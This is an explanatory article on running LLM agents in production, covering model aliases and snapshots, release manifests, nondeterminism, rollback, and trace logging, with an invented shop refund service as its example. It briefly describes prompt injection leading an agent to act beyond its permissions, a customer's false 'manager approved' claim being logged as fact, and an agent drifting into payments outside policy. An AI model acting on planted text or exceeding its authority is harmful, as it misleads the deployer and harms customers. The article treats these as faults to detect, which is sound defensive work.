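# Running LLM agents in production: monitoring, versioning, logging and retirement, and what they contribute to safety

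## What does it take to run LLM agents in production?

An LLM agent is a system in which a large language model (LLM) chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by calling tools, which can do anything from looking up a database record to transferring money. Businesses use agents to process insurance claims, help customers, diagnose faults in computer systems and migrate old code. Running an agent in production means keeping it working for real users after its release. Its operators have to know which version of each part is live, record what the agent does, notice when its behaviour changes, repair it, and eventually withdraw it. Software engineers have long had routines for all of this, but those routines suit agents poorly.

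### A refund service

An online shop might handle refund requests with three agents. Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The coordinator agent reads the message and divides the work between a policy agent and a payment agent. The policy agent looks up the order, compares it with the shop's refund rules and reports that the customer qualifies. The payment agent then issues the refund, and the coordinator writes the reply.

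Each of the three relies on a *model*, a neural network that takes in text and returns text. The shop did not train the model. A *provider*, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, runs it on its own machines. The shop's software sends requests to the provider through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. The shop is the *deployer*, the organisation that runs the agent and has to answer to customers for what the agent does.

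The model only returns text, so an agent also needs a *harness*, the software that builds the model's context, runs its tool calls and manages its memory. The context is all the text the model receives at one step. For a shop's customer service agent, it starts with the *system prompt*, which contains the shop's standing instructions (refund damaged goods within 30 days, pass anything above £100 to a person), followed by the customer's message and the results of any earlier tool calls. The harness also supplies a list of *tools*, each with a name and a description in plain English. When the model returns a request to call the refund tool for a certain order and amount, the harness makes the call, adds the result to the context and sends the updated context back to the model. The loop ends when the model returns an answer instead of a tool call, or when the harness reaches a step limit.

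*Memory* can be short-term or long-term. The context is the short-term memory, and because its length is limited, the harness may have to drop or condense older material. Long-term memory is a store outside the model. The harness might save a note there that this customer has already had two broken parcels, and retrieve it when the same customer writes again.

### From DevOps to AgentOps

The shop's engineers would probably start from DevOps, a set of practices that joined software development with IT operations, which separate departments used to handle. DevOps teams keep their code under version control, test each change automatically, release often and in small steps, and return to the earlier release (roll back) when a new one fails. These practices work well when the code determines how the software behaves.

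A machine learning system's behaviour depends on its training data as well as its code. MLOps, which took shape in the mid-2010s, therefore added versioning of data and models, retraining, and monitoring for drift. Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs or behaviour that does not come from a deliberate release.

The IBM researchers Waldemar Hummer and Vinod Muthusamy were using the word "ModelOps" by December 2018, in a talk on building AI workflows from reusable parts. *ModelOps* (Hummer, Muthusamy and colleagues, 2019) then proposed a cloud platform for managing AI applications through their whole life. The research firm Gartner uses the word for something broader and more managerial. Its undated glossary entry, *Artificial Intelligence Model Operationalization (ModelOps)*, covers the governance and life cycle of all AI and decision models, including sets of rules and knowledge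 graphs, and reserves MLOps for machine-learning models. The entry existed by 2020, when its list of models included "agent-based models", a term that usually refers to a kind of simulation. The current list has "agents". *Build 3 Operations Management Skills for AI Success* (Goasduff, 2021), a Gartner article, put ModelOps at the core of a company's AI strategy, next to DevOps and DataOps, a discipline for data pipelines.

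Few people keep to these boundaries. For example, IBM's product literature lists model development, deployment, monitoring and governance under ModelOps, but the same list would describe MLOps equally well.

LLMOps emerged when companies began building on models that others had trained. The work moved from training towards managing prompts and retrieved documents and checking the model's output. *Architecting AgentOps Needs CHANGE* (Biswas, Bhatt and Vaidhyanathan, 2026) argues that LLMOps still treats the model as one component of a managed pipeline, which leaves out systems where the model picks the actions. AgentOps is meant to cover such systems. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines AgentOps as the use of operational techniques to maintain agent systems. It separates AgentOps from AgenticOps, in which agents maintain other systems,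 and from AIOps, the older practice of automating IT operations with machine learning.

### Why agents are harder to operate than ordinary software

An LLM agent can take different steps on the same refund request on different days, because the model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment and the software that serves it usually draws from those probabilities at random. Small error rates also compound over many steps. If each step has an independent 98% chance of being right, a ten-step task succeeds about 82% of the time (0.98^10) and a fifty-step task about 36% of the time (0.98^50). These figures are only a rough guide, since real errors are not independent and agents sometimes correct their own, but they show why a single successful test run is weak evidence that an agent is reliable.

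The shop's rules are also written as sentences in a prompt, where ordinary software would have conditions in code. No compiler checks them, and the agent often breaks them without causing a technical error, so standard monitoring misses the failure. Wang, Pei and colleagues describe a medical scheduling agent that is instructed to keep a patient's appointment until it has confirmed a new one. The agent cancels first and then finds no free slot. Every tool call returns a success code, so a monitor that looks for errors raises no alarm. In their other example, an agent classifies a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and reimburses it, and the trace (the linked record of everything done to serve one request) looks normal.

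Other organisations own much of the system. The provider can change the model, sometimes without public notice, and the company that runs an outside tool can change what that tool accepts or returns. As a result, the shop's refund service may behave differently even when its own engineers have changed nothing.

Rolling back an agent also does not undo its effects on the outside world. A rollback can replace a website's faulty pages, but it does not recover a refund that the payment agent sent to the wrong person.

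Biswas and colleagues go further and argue that versioning and rollback stop working once agents keep learning after release. They imagine a support agent that handles thousands of complaints and gradually starts making goodwill payments outside company policy, while a logistics agent increasingly favours efficiency, until their recommendations conflict. The original prompt is still on file, but it records only where the support agent started. This is a position paper with an invented scenario and no measurements. How far the objection applies depends on how much an agent carries over from one case to the next. If the shop clears the memory after every request and the model's weights stay fixed, the agent can't accumulate such learning. But if the shop keeps a long-lived memory store, it would have to version the store as well as the prompt.

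### The AgentOps survey's framework

Wang and colleagues divide the work into four stages and illustrate them with a refund system. The policy agent's output format changes, so it returns a "reason" where the refund tool requires a "refund reason code", and the tool rejects the request. *Monitoring* collects the measurements, logs and traces that show the failure. *Anomaly detection* flags the abnormal pattern. *Root cause localisation* traces the rejection to its source, the policy agent. *Resolution* restores a checkpoint, a copy of the system's state saved before the fault, and replays the affected steps.

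The survey sorts faults by where they arise. Within an agent, the model may make false statements, reason badly, call the wrong tool or give it malformed inputs, lose instructions from memory, or act beyond its permissions, possibly because an attacker planted text for it to read. Faults between agents include unclear division of roles, bad plans from the coordinator, floods of redundant messages, and errors about when to stop, such as declaring a task finished too early or delegating it in circles until it times out.

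This sorting is not settled. *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same survey, put security faults in the between-agents group. Either choice is defensible, since an attacker may compromise the policy agent to make the payment agent act.

The earlier version also gives a formal definition of a faulty step, taken from previous research on attributing failures. Write a run as σ = (s₀, a₁, s₁, …, aₜ, sₜ), where each s is a state of the system and each a is an action. Let f(σ) be 1 if the run completes its task and 0 if it fails, and let g(σ, i) be the same run with action i corrected. Step i is faulty if

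f(σ) = 0 and f(g(σ, i)) = 1.

Under this definition, a step qualifies if the run failed and correcting that step alone would have made it succeed. This is hard to apply. Several steps may qualify, because a correction late in the run can sometimes make up for an early mistake. If two errors are each enough to make the run fail, no step qualifies. And since a model's output varies, a rerun may succeed or fail by chance. The survey itself notes two other limitations, that the fault can lie in the prompt, before the run begins, and that a run can finish normally with a wrong answer.

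For the 2026 version, Wang and colleagues tested the stages on 32 small tasks, each run three times. In 72 of the 96 runs they planted a fault, such as choosing the wrong order or skipping the policy check. A run passed only if it ended in the correct state with no unsafe operation along the way. With no intervention, 25% of runs passed. When a repair module was applied after failed runs, 99% of runs ended in the correct state, but only 50% passed, because the repair could not undo the fact that an unsafe operation, such as altering the wrong order, had already happened. Detecting faults during the run raised the pass rate to 85.4%. Adding root cause localisation made two more runs pass, too few to count as a reliable gain.

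The detector caught all 72 planted faults and raised no false alarms in the 24 clean runs, but these results somewhat overstate how well it would work with live customers. The result about timing seems more reliable. Even with perfect detection, some runs failed because the agent completed an irreversible action before the next check.

### How organisations ran agents in 2025

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) conducted the first large study of real deployments, *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams, 14 with systems in full production and 6 with pilots, and surveyed 306 practitioners. Their main results come from the 86 survey responses that described a system in production or pilot use. Every survey question was optional, so many of the percentages are based on far fewer than 86 answers.

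| Finding | Share | Based on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At most 10 steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey answers |
| Fewer than 5 steps before a person intervenes | 47% | 60 survey answers |
| More than one model in the system | 59% | 22 survey answers |
| People check outputs | 74% | 31 survey answers |
| Another model judges outputs | 52% | 31 survey answers |
| Off-the-shelf model with no further training | 70% | 20 interviews |
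| No benchmark set | 75% | 20 interviews |

The sample is also skewed. Pan and colleagues recruited through their professional networks and through agent-focused events and courses, several of them linked to Berkeley. The interviewed teams are mostly in the Americas, and all had their companies' permission to talk. Because the researchers looked for agents that had reached users, projects abandoned earlier are largely missing. The answers are unaudited self-reports, and the researchers ask readers to treat the results as qualitative evidence "rather than as fixed prevalence estimates".

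Most of the interviewed teams tightly limited what their agents could do. Sixteen of the 20 used workflows that people had laid out in advance. One insurance agent always looks up coverage, reviews medical necessity and searches for risks, in that order, and has freedom only within each step. Six teams gave their agents read-only access, and three kept them in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the real environment. About half of the surveyed systems (52%) served the company's own employees, where mistakes do less harm and an expert is close by. Teams narrowed the job until the agent could do it, which largely explains how agents reach production even though practitioners most often name reliability and related technical performance as their biggest difficulty. At many of these companies, the payment agent in the refund service would draft a refund for a person to approve.

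The step limits are probably the most outdated of these figures. The interviewed teams were running models such as Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which are well behind what providers sell at the end of 2026. Wang and colleagues describe recent agent software, including Claude Code, that builds its own workflow and revises it during the task, nearly the opposite of the fixed sequences in the interviews. They do not count how many deployers work this way, so the size of the change is less clear than its direction.

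In Pan and colleagues' survey, 74% of deployed agents were evaluated by humans. The paper says these agents "depend primarily on human evaluation", but respondents could select several methods, so the figure doesn't show how many relied on human checks most. The interviews do support the general point that teams depend on human evaluation. Every team that used a model as a judge also used human review, and some sent experts the low-confidence answers along with a random sample of the confident ones.

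Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark, meaning a curated set of tasks with expected outputs. They relied on user feedback, production monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions on live users. The reasons are mostly practical. Regulated industries have little public data, and some teams spent months collecting and labelling their own. Feedback can also be slow. The insurance team learns of some errors only through financial losses or delayed approvals for patients. But without a benchmark, a team has no fixed test to run before and after a change, which becomes a problem as soon as the provider offers a new model.

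Prompts, harnesses and evaluations are built around the behaviour of one particular model, so a newer model can break them even if it is more capable. Pan and colleagues cite a team that had to keep legacy models running alongside newer ones in its end-to-end software development assistant. Upgrades also discourage teams from training models further for their own purposes, since they would have to pay for that training again with each new version. A prompt that the refund shop's engineers have adjusted over months to suit one model may work much less well with the next, and they can go back to an old release only while the provider still serves the model it was written for.

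## What has to be versioned, and can an old version be restored?

To restore last month's refund service, an engineer has to know what it consisted of. The shop's code repository records only part of that, because other people and the agents themselves can change the rest.

Nine components matter for most agents, and a few need explaining. *Request settings* are sent with each call to the model. One of the most important is *reasoning effort*, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers. A tool's *schema* is the formal list of inputs it accepts. A *retrieval index* is a searchable store of documents, such as the refund rules, from which the harness copies relevant passages into the context. *Routing rules* decide which model or agent handles a request. A *hash* is a short value computed from a file's contents, so two files with the same hash are almost certainly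 identical.

| Component | Who can change it | How to fix a version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Provider | Name a snapshot, not an alias |
| Reasoning effort and other request settings | Deployer, but a gateway or client library can alter or drop them | Set every value explicitly; record the gateway, library and API version |
| System prompt | Deployer | Number each version and record its hash |
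| Tool descriptions and schemas | Deployer, or the company that runs the tool | Keep a copy of the full text and its hash |
| Retrieval index | Anyone who edits the documents or rebuilds the index | Version the documents, the indexing model and the build settings |
| Memory | The agent, on every run | Keep dated copies; label each entry with the release that wrote it |
| Safety filters | Provider and deployer, each for its own | Pin the deployer's own; the provider's are usually out of reach |
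| Routing rules | Provider and deployer, each for its own | Same as for safety filters |
| Harness code | Deployer, and the maintainers of any software it relies on | Record the code commit and the exact version of every library |

Deployers have less control over some of the items in these rows than they might expect. For example, OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests to many providers, ignored its own reasoning-effort setting for Claude 4.6 and newer models until 22 June 2026, when it began passing the setting on. A deployer that had been requesting low effort would have started getting it that day, without changing its code.

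A tool can also change while its name and schema stay the same. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, on 7 October 2026 the web-fetching tool in its managed agent service stopped opening any address that had not already appeared in the session, for instance in a user's message or a search result. This makes it harder for an attacker to extract data. But an address in the system prompt does not count as having appeared, so an agent whose system prompt told it to read a courier's tracking page would have lost access to that page.

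The harness has to be versioned too. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) cites an experiment in which Ben Sghaier and colleagues held the model fixed and compared 35 harness releases. Tokens (words or word fragments) per task rose by more than 70%, with no significant gain in the share of tasks solved.

### Aliases and snapshots

A *snapshot* is one fixed version of a model, named by an identifier that is meant never to change. An *alias* is a name that the provider can redirect to newer snapshots.

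The Chinese AI company DeepSeek offered its chat model under the alias deepseek-chat. DeepSeek's *Change Log* lists ten releases under that alias from 17 May 2024 to 1 December 2025: V2-0517, V2-0628, V2.5, V2.5-1210, V3, V3-0324, V3.1, V3.1-Terminus, V3.2-Exp and V3.2. Some releases fixed problems, and others were new generations of the model. V3.1-Terminus reduced the mixing of Chinese and English in answers, and V3.2-Exp replaced it after a week. V3-0324 called tools more accurately than the version before it, an improvement that a deployer would still want to test. In April 2026 DeepSeek switched the alias to another model, V4-Flash, and announced that it would discontinue the alias in July.

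DeepSeek published each of these changes, so none was a silent update, which *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines as a change that materially affects behaviour without public disclosure. A deployer who read the log would have known about the changes, but could not have stayed on the earlier model by continuing to use the same model name.

The model behind a name can also change when the name includes a version number. DeepSeek began serving a retrained model under the name deepseek-v4-flash on 31 July 2026, then retired that model in September and temporarily routed the name to V4.1 Flash. In October, it moved the newer name deepseek-flash to an updated model.

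Some of Anthropic's fixed model names are easy to mistake for aliases. The name claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias for a snapshot with a date in its name, but claude-sonnet-4-6, which has the same format, is itself a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that the company dropped dates from its snapshot names with the 4.6 generation, and calls it a common misconception that the new names can switch to a different snapshot. Abraham and Bucknall give claude-sonnet-4-6 as an example of an alias in one passage and treat the 4.6 names as fixed in another.

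Abraham and Bucknall scored the public documentation of nine providers. All nine offered dated or versioned names, but only five documented a name that a deployer could pin to one snapshot, and only two published a central list of what each alias currently pointed to. One person scored the documentation and a co-author audited the evidence. The counts cover only what providers document, and providers may do more than that. The usual advice is to pin a snapshot. In 2025, Anthropic's *Models overview* recommended using specific versions in production. At the time, Anthropic's aliases typically moved within a week of a new release.

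Pinning a snapshot fixes the weights but not the rest of the serving system. Anthropic warns that its request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change under the same model name, and that such an update is the most likely cause if a previously stable model starts to behave differently. The serving system also differs between hosts. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not, and that Together AI publishes the numerical precision at which it serves OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, while Groq does not for the same model. The hosting company Replicate comes closest to guaranteeing what a name refers to, because it names each deployment by a hash of its contents. With most other services, the deployer has to trust the provider on this.

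### A release manifest for the refund service

A *release manifest* records the exact version of every component in a release. Here are invented manifests for two releases of the shop's policy agent.

| Component | Release 41 (12 October) | Release 42 (2 November) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model and host | claude-sonnet-5-5, Claude API | Same |
| Reasoning effort | Medium | Same |
| Client library and API version | Python SDK 1.12.0, 2023-06-01 | Python SDK 2.0.0, 2026-10-21 |
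| System prompt | Version 17, hash 9c1e | Same |
| Order look-up tool | Version 6, hash 77ab | Same |
| Retrieval index | Refund rules of 1 October, hash d204 | Refund rules of 30 October, hash 51fe |
| Memory | Format 3, copy of 12 October | Format 3, copy of 2 November |
| Safety filters | Shop's filter version 5; provider's unknown | Same |
| Routing rules | Version 8 (above £100 to a person) | Same |
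| Harness | Commit 4f2a91 | Same |

Both releases have the same code, prompt and model, so an engineer who looked only at those would think they were identical. Suppose that after release 42 the policy agent starts to refuse refunds for kettles reported broken after 14 days, although the prompt allows 30. The manifests differ only in the client library, the retrieval index and the memory. The engineer runs the failing requests through release 42 with the old index, and the refusals stop. Someone had added a supplier's page about 14-day returns to the refund rules.

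The client library's version can change by accident, because the shop's build installs whichever version is newest. On 21 October 2026 Anthropic released client libraries that send its new API version by default, so a routine rebuild of the same code changed the interface between the agent and the model. The change turned out to be harmless here.

A full manifest would include the same table for the coordinator and the payment agent, because mismatched versions can cause faults between agents. It would also keep the "unknown" entries. The release date is often the only clue to which of the provider's filters and routers were running.

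### How teams keep track of prompts

The simplest place to keep a prompt is the code repository. Every edit there has an author, a date and a message, and a colleague can review the change before it goes live.

A *prompt registry* is a store for prompts that lets the staff who know the refund rules edit a prompt without releasing new code. Each save creates a numbered version that nobody can alter. A label such as "production" points to one version, and the harness fetches the version with that label. A careful team compares the old and new text, runs its tests and gets a second person's approval before moving the label. It can undo the change by moving the label back. InfoQ's *The Platform Engineering Playbook for Production LLMs* (2026) argues for a shared registry based on its author's experience with an inventory system that gave made-up recommendations. Because the label is an alias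 like deepseek-chat, the version it points to can change, so the manifest should record the version number and hash.

Public repositories suggest that many developers document prompt changes poorly. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) traced 1,262 prompt changes in 243 GitHub projects up to August 2024. Developers mostly added or modified text, usually while building a new feature, and some edits left prompts that contradicted themselves. Only 21.9% of the changes were documented in the commit message, and some of those messages were as vague as "Tweak prompts". A language model identified the messages that mentioned prompts, so the figure is approximate, and developers may have explained some changes elsewhere. Still, an engineer often couldn't learn the reason for an old prompt from the commit history.

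More recent studies look at instruction files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, which tell coding agents how to work in a project. *Agent READMEs* (2025) counted 5,655 commits to Claude Code's files alone and concluded that developers actively maintain these files. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025), however, found that 50% of 155 AGENTS.md files had never changed and 23% had changed once. Both findings can be true because a few files change often. In the second study, the 6% of files with at least ten commits accounted for 37% of the total. The format was also new in 2025, so many files had existed only briefly.

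One person usually maintains an agent's instruction file. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) found that the main author's share of ownership averaged 96% for AGENTS.md and 91% for CLAUDE.md. If that person leaves, nobody else may know why an instruction exists, although others may have reviewed the edits without being listed as authors. Projects with both files also tend to cover the same topics in each. The median topic overlap was 0.93, where 1 means identical coverage, so it is easy to correct one file and forget the other.

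All of these studies cover open-source projects. Companies that run customer-facing agents may keep better records, or worse ones.

### Why the same input can give different outputs

Even if the engineer restores every row of release 41, the random draw that picks each token can still change the answer.

The probabilities in that draw come from a score z that the model gives each token:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

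T is the *temperature*, and a higher value makes unlikely tokens more likely. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give the example of a support agent with four options, each treated as a single token: look up the order (score 2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask for clarification (1.0) or deny the request (−1.0). At T = 1 the agent looks up the order with probability 63.7% and denies the request with probability 1.9%. At T = 2 the probabilities are 45.3% and 7.9%, and at T = 0.5 they are 86.9% and 0.1%. Two related settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top_k keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top_p keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

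Systems that accept a temperature of 0 usually pick the highest-scoring token every time instead of drawing one at random, but the same prompt still often produces different outputs. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, ran each prompt 20 or 30 times at temperature 0 and divided the number of distinct answers by the number of runs. The ratio was 0.24 for OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, or roughly five to seven different answers per prompt, and 0.09 for a small Llama model on a local machine. At a temperature of 0.7, it was 0.99 for both. The study was small and used older models, and it counted any change of wording as a new answer, so the answers probably varied less in meaning than in wording.

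Computers round numbers to a limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 0.4 to 100 and rounds the result to 100. Adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total of 100.8 rounds to 101. A model does billions of such additions. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one scores higher, and every later token then depends on different text. For an agent, the changed token may be the name of a tool.

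A provider's server processes many customers' requests together in a *batch*, and the size of the batch affects how the chip groups its additions, which changes their order. In September 2025 researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab concluded that varying load, and therefore varying batch size, is the primary reason nearly all LLM services are nondeterministic (quoted in Willison, 2025). The answer to a refund request can therefore depend on how many other people are using the same server. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different outputs in the lab's experiment.

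The researchers also wrote replacement routines whose results do not depend on batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that these gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs of an 8-billion-parameter model, at an overhead of about 61.5%, which another team later cut to about 34%. The slowdown can also affect other users. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a server that produced 931 tokens a second for eleven ordinary requests. When one of the eleven required a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower routines and output fell to about 415 tokens a second. *LLM-42* proposes generating text at normal speed, checking the requests that need repeatability, and redoing any part that fails the check.

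Caching, like batching, can change a model's answer to the same request. Servers save time by reusing stored calculations for text they have already processed, such as a long system prompt. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent requests one at a time, so that other customers' requests could not affect the results, and still found that cached and uncached processing could give different answers. *Vosti* (2026) argues that repeatability therefore has to cover the whole serving system, including the scheduler and the cache. Deployers that run an open-weight model on their own machines can do this at their own expense, but those that rent a model through an API depend on the provider to offer it.

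Providers may also withdraw the controls that reduce variation. Anthropic's *API versions* records that the version of 21 October 2026 removed temperature, top_p and top_k, and any request that includes one of them now returns an error on every model. This changed little for the newest models, because earlier API versions already reject non-default values on Claude 4.7 and later, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, which recommends guiding the model through the prompt instead. A prompt can make one answer much more likely, but the model still samples its output at random.

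Judging by Nicholson's gap between 0.24 and 0.99, deployers have lost a way to remove most of the variation in outputs, though temperature 0 never guaranteed identical ones. A team that tests a Claude agent now has to run each task several times and compare success rates. It should also check that the settings in its manifest take effect. OpenRouter ignores the sampling settings for Claude Opus 4.7 instead of rejecting them, so a manifest could list "temperature 0" for years with no effect on the model.

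### Replaying a run and rerunning it

When a customer complains about last Tuesday's refund decision, the engineer can replay the run or rerun it.

Hydari and Iqbal describe an agent's work as a loop. In each round, the model produces an output from the current state, the harness turns that output into an action, the outside world returns an observation, and the harness updates the state. In a *replay*, the engineer feeds the recorded outputs and observations back through the harness without running the model or any tools. The replay follows the original course as long as the harness is unchanged and the recording is complete. The engineer can use it to see which passage of the refund rules the policy agent was given, or to test a repair to the harness code, such as a new check on refund amounts. But a replay can't show what the model would have done with a better prompt, because the model's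 outputs come from the recording.

A *rerun* sends the original request through a live system, and the model generates a new answer. This can test a new prompt, but for the reasons above, one rerun is weak evidence. The rerun also needs a dummy payment tool, or the customer will get a second refund.

Many tests run a live model against recorded tool results. This works until the model makes a tool call that was not in the original run. If it tries to fetch a delivery photograph, for example, and the original run never fetched one, the engineer has to invent a result or stop the test.

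Some providers restrict how engineers can replay a recorded conversation with changes. With Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic rejects a request that changes the system prompt, the tools or an earlier message but still includes the model's reasoning from a later turn. An engineer therefore can't correct the system prompt and continue from a later step with the recorded reasoning in place.

### What a return to old code leaves behind

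Reverting to release 41 restores the harness, the prompts and the shop's own settings, but it can't restore a retired model. Anthropic, for example, returns an error when a request names one. Reverting may also remove information from conversations in progress. If the shop moves a conversation from Claude Fable 5.2 back to an older model, the API drops the reasoning that Fable produced. The request still succeeds, so the agent continues without that reasoning and the shop sees no error.

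Memory is harder to restore because the agent keeps writing to it. Suppose release 42 saved a note that a certain customer never needs to send photographs of damaged goods. After the rollback, release 41 retrieves the note and follows it. The shop could restore the copy of the memory store from 12 October, but it would lose every correct note written since, including one about a customer's change of address. If each entry carries the number of the release that wrote it, the engineer can set aside only the notes from release 42. Even then, release 41 may have written new notes based on the bad ones. A new release can also change the store's format so that the old harness can't read it, which is why the manifest lists a format number.

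The shop can't restore outside data to an earlier version. Since the original run, the order database has recorded new deliveries and refunds, the courier has updated its tracking page, and the customer may have written again. The shop can rebuild its retrieval index if it kept the old documents and can still run the same indexing model. For a web page or another company's database, it has only what the harness saved at the time. If the courier's page showed "delivered damaged" last Tuesday and shows "delivered" today, a rerun under release 41 may refuse a refund that the original run correctly approved.

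## What should an agent's logs record?

Most of what an agent reads and does is lost unless the harness saves it, so the team running the agent has to decide what to record before anything goes wrong.

Software teams collect metrics, logs and traces. A *metric* is a number measured over time, such as refunds per hour or seconds per model call. Metrics take up little space and suit alarms, but you can't use them to explain an individual case. A *log* is a series of dated entries that each describe one event. A *trace* covers one whole request and consists of timed steps called *spans*. Each span except the first records which span started it (its parent), so the spans form a tree.

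Wang and colleagues give sample records for the failure in which the policy agent returns a "reason" instead of a "refund reason code". A metric would show only that more refunds were failing. The log has a warning that the policy agent's output lacked the expected fields and, a third of a second later, an error from the refund tool. The trace contains the output and the tool call that the next agent built from it. Here the log is enough to find the fault because someone had written a check for those fields. Without that check, the engineer would need the trace.

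### One refund, span by span

Suppose the cracked kettle cost £129, enough that the shop's rules require a person to approve the refund. This invented trace leaves out a few model calls.

| Span | Parent | Start | Length | Contents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Customer's request | None | 0.0 s | 412.0 s | Message about the kettle |
| 2. Coordinator's model call | 1 | 0.2 s | 2.1 s | Request to consult the policy agent |
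| 3. Handoff to policy agent | 1 | 2.4 s | 6.0 s | Task text from the coordinator |
| 4. Order look-up | 3 | 3.9 s | 0.3 s | Argument: order 5518. Result: kettle, £129, delivered 9 October |
| 5. Policy agent's model call | 3 | 4.3 s | 3.9 s | Refund rules supplied; verdict that the customer qualifies |
| 6. Handoff to payment agent | 1 | 8.6 s | 399.8 s | Task text: refund £129 on order 5518 |
| 7. Approval | 6 | 10.5 s | 394.0 s | Proposed refund; approved by employee 27 |
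| 8. Refund | 6 | 404.6 s | 0.9 s | Arguments: order 5518, £129. Result: payment reference |
| 9. Coordinator's reply | 1 | 408.9 s | 2.8 s | Text sent to the customer |

Nearly all of the 412 seconds went on waiting for employee 27, so a faster model would barely help.

The handoff spans contain the exact task text because a coordinator can leave things out. If it didn't mention that the customer had sent a photograph, the policy agent might refuse the refund for lack of evidence, and the policy agent's own spans would look reasonable. The approval span needs to record the exact refund that the employee saw. If the payment agent showed her £129 and then sent £192, comparing spans 7 and 8 would reveal the difference, but not if the approval entry read only "approved". The payment reference in span 8 lets the shop check its trace against the payment company's records.

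Each kind of span needs its own fields, in addition to a common set.

| Span | Fields |
| --- | --- |
| Every span | IDs of the trace, the span and its parent; start and end times; status; agent's name; release manifest's identifier; identity on whose authority the agent acted |
| Model call | Model requested and model that answered; request settings; input and output; tokens used; why the model stopped |
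| Handoff | Sending and receiving agents; task text |
| Tool call | Tool's name and version; call ID; arguments; result or error |
| Retrieval from memory or documents | Query; ID and version of each item returned |
| Approval | Exact action proposed; what the approver saw; approver; decision |
| Final action | Reference number from the outside system |

The manifest's identifier takes a few bytes and lets an engineer look up the prompt, retrieval index and settings that produced the span. The date is a poor substitute because the old and new releases both handle requests during a gradual rollout.

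### Whose authority?

The payment company's records may show only that an account called "refund-service" sent £129. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026), following work by Chan and colleagues, describes attribution as establishing which agent, user or organisation is responsible for an action. In the kettle refund, the customer made the request, employee 27 approved it, and the payment agent called the tool with the shop's credentials. The trace should have separate fields for the agent that acted, the person or rule that authorised the action, and the account the agent used (but never the password or key).

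The harness should fill in the authority field from the login session or the approval system. If the model filled it in, a customer could write "your manager has already approved this" and the model might log the claim as fact. Wang and colleagues include misusing delegated credentials and acting under an unverified identity among an agent's security faults. When a compromised agent gets another agent to act for it, an investigator can spot this only if the original authority stays attached to the request through each handoff.

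### OpenTelemetry's conventions

These records are less useful if each tool names things differently. *Observability in 2026*, a post by a practitioner, describes teams that had metrics, logs and traces but still took four hours to find a bad release, because each kind of record was in a separate tool with its own naming scheme.

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that provides common formats and software libraries for all three. Its *semantic conventions* for generative AI specify what to call each operation and field. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers the creation and running of agents, with fields for an agent's ID, name, version and conversation. It has separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered, with "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613" as examples, so a deployer that uses an alias can record which snapshot answered if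 the provider reports it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers document retrieval and tool calls, among other operations. Further conventions cover individual providers and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect models to tools.

OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows a trace from the coding assistant VS Code Copilot. The top span covers the agent, and the spans below it each cover one model call or tool call. OpenTelemetry's conventions also define metrics for the length of model calls and the number of tokens used.

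The shop would still have to add its own fields for approvals and for the authority behind an action, because as of April 2026 the agent and tool-call spans had no standard fields for either. The agent's version field could hold the manifest's identifier.

The conventions are also unfinished. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes to the generative AI part in every version from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the provider field in 1.37. In June 2026 the project moved this part to its own repository. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that it still had the status "Development" and no official release on 21 August, and *Day 29｜展望：OpenTelemetry GenAI 語意慣例的下一步與生態系演進* (Fngi, 2026) notes that it was still in development in early October. Fngi warns that when a library update renames a field, a dashboard that filters by the old name can miss data without showing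 an error. If the shop's count of failed refunds drops to zero after an update, someone should check whether a field name has changed.

Adoption is growing despite this. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic began a public beta in October 2026 for exporting traces from its platform in OpenTelemetry's format. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) reports that adding tracing to a new agent framework still takes substantial engineering time. OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of agents can do much of that work while engineers review the plan and the code.

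### Following a request between agents

The refund trace forms a single tree only if all three agents use the same trace ID. When the coordinator calls the policy agent, the coordinator's harness attaches the *trace context*: the trace ID, the ID of the current span and a flag for whether to keep the trace. Web requests usually carry it in a header called traceparent. The policy agent's harness reads the header and starts its own span under the coordinator's. Ordinary code should copy these values, since a model might drop or alter an ID.

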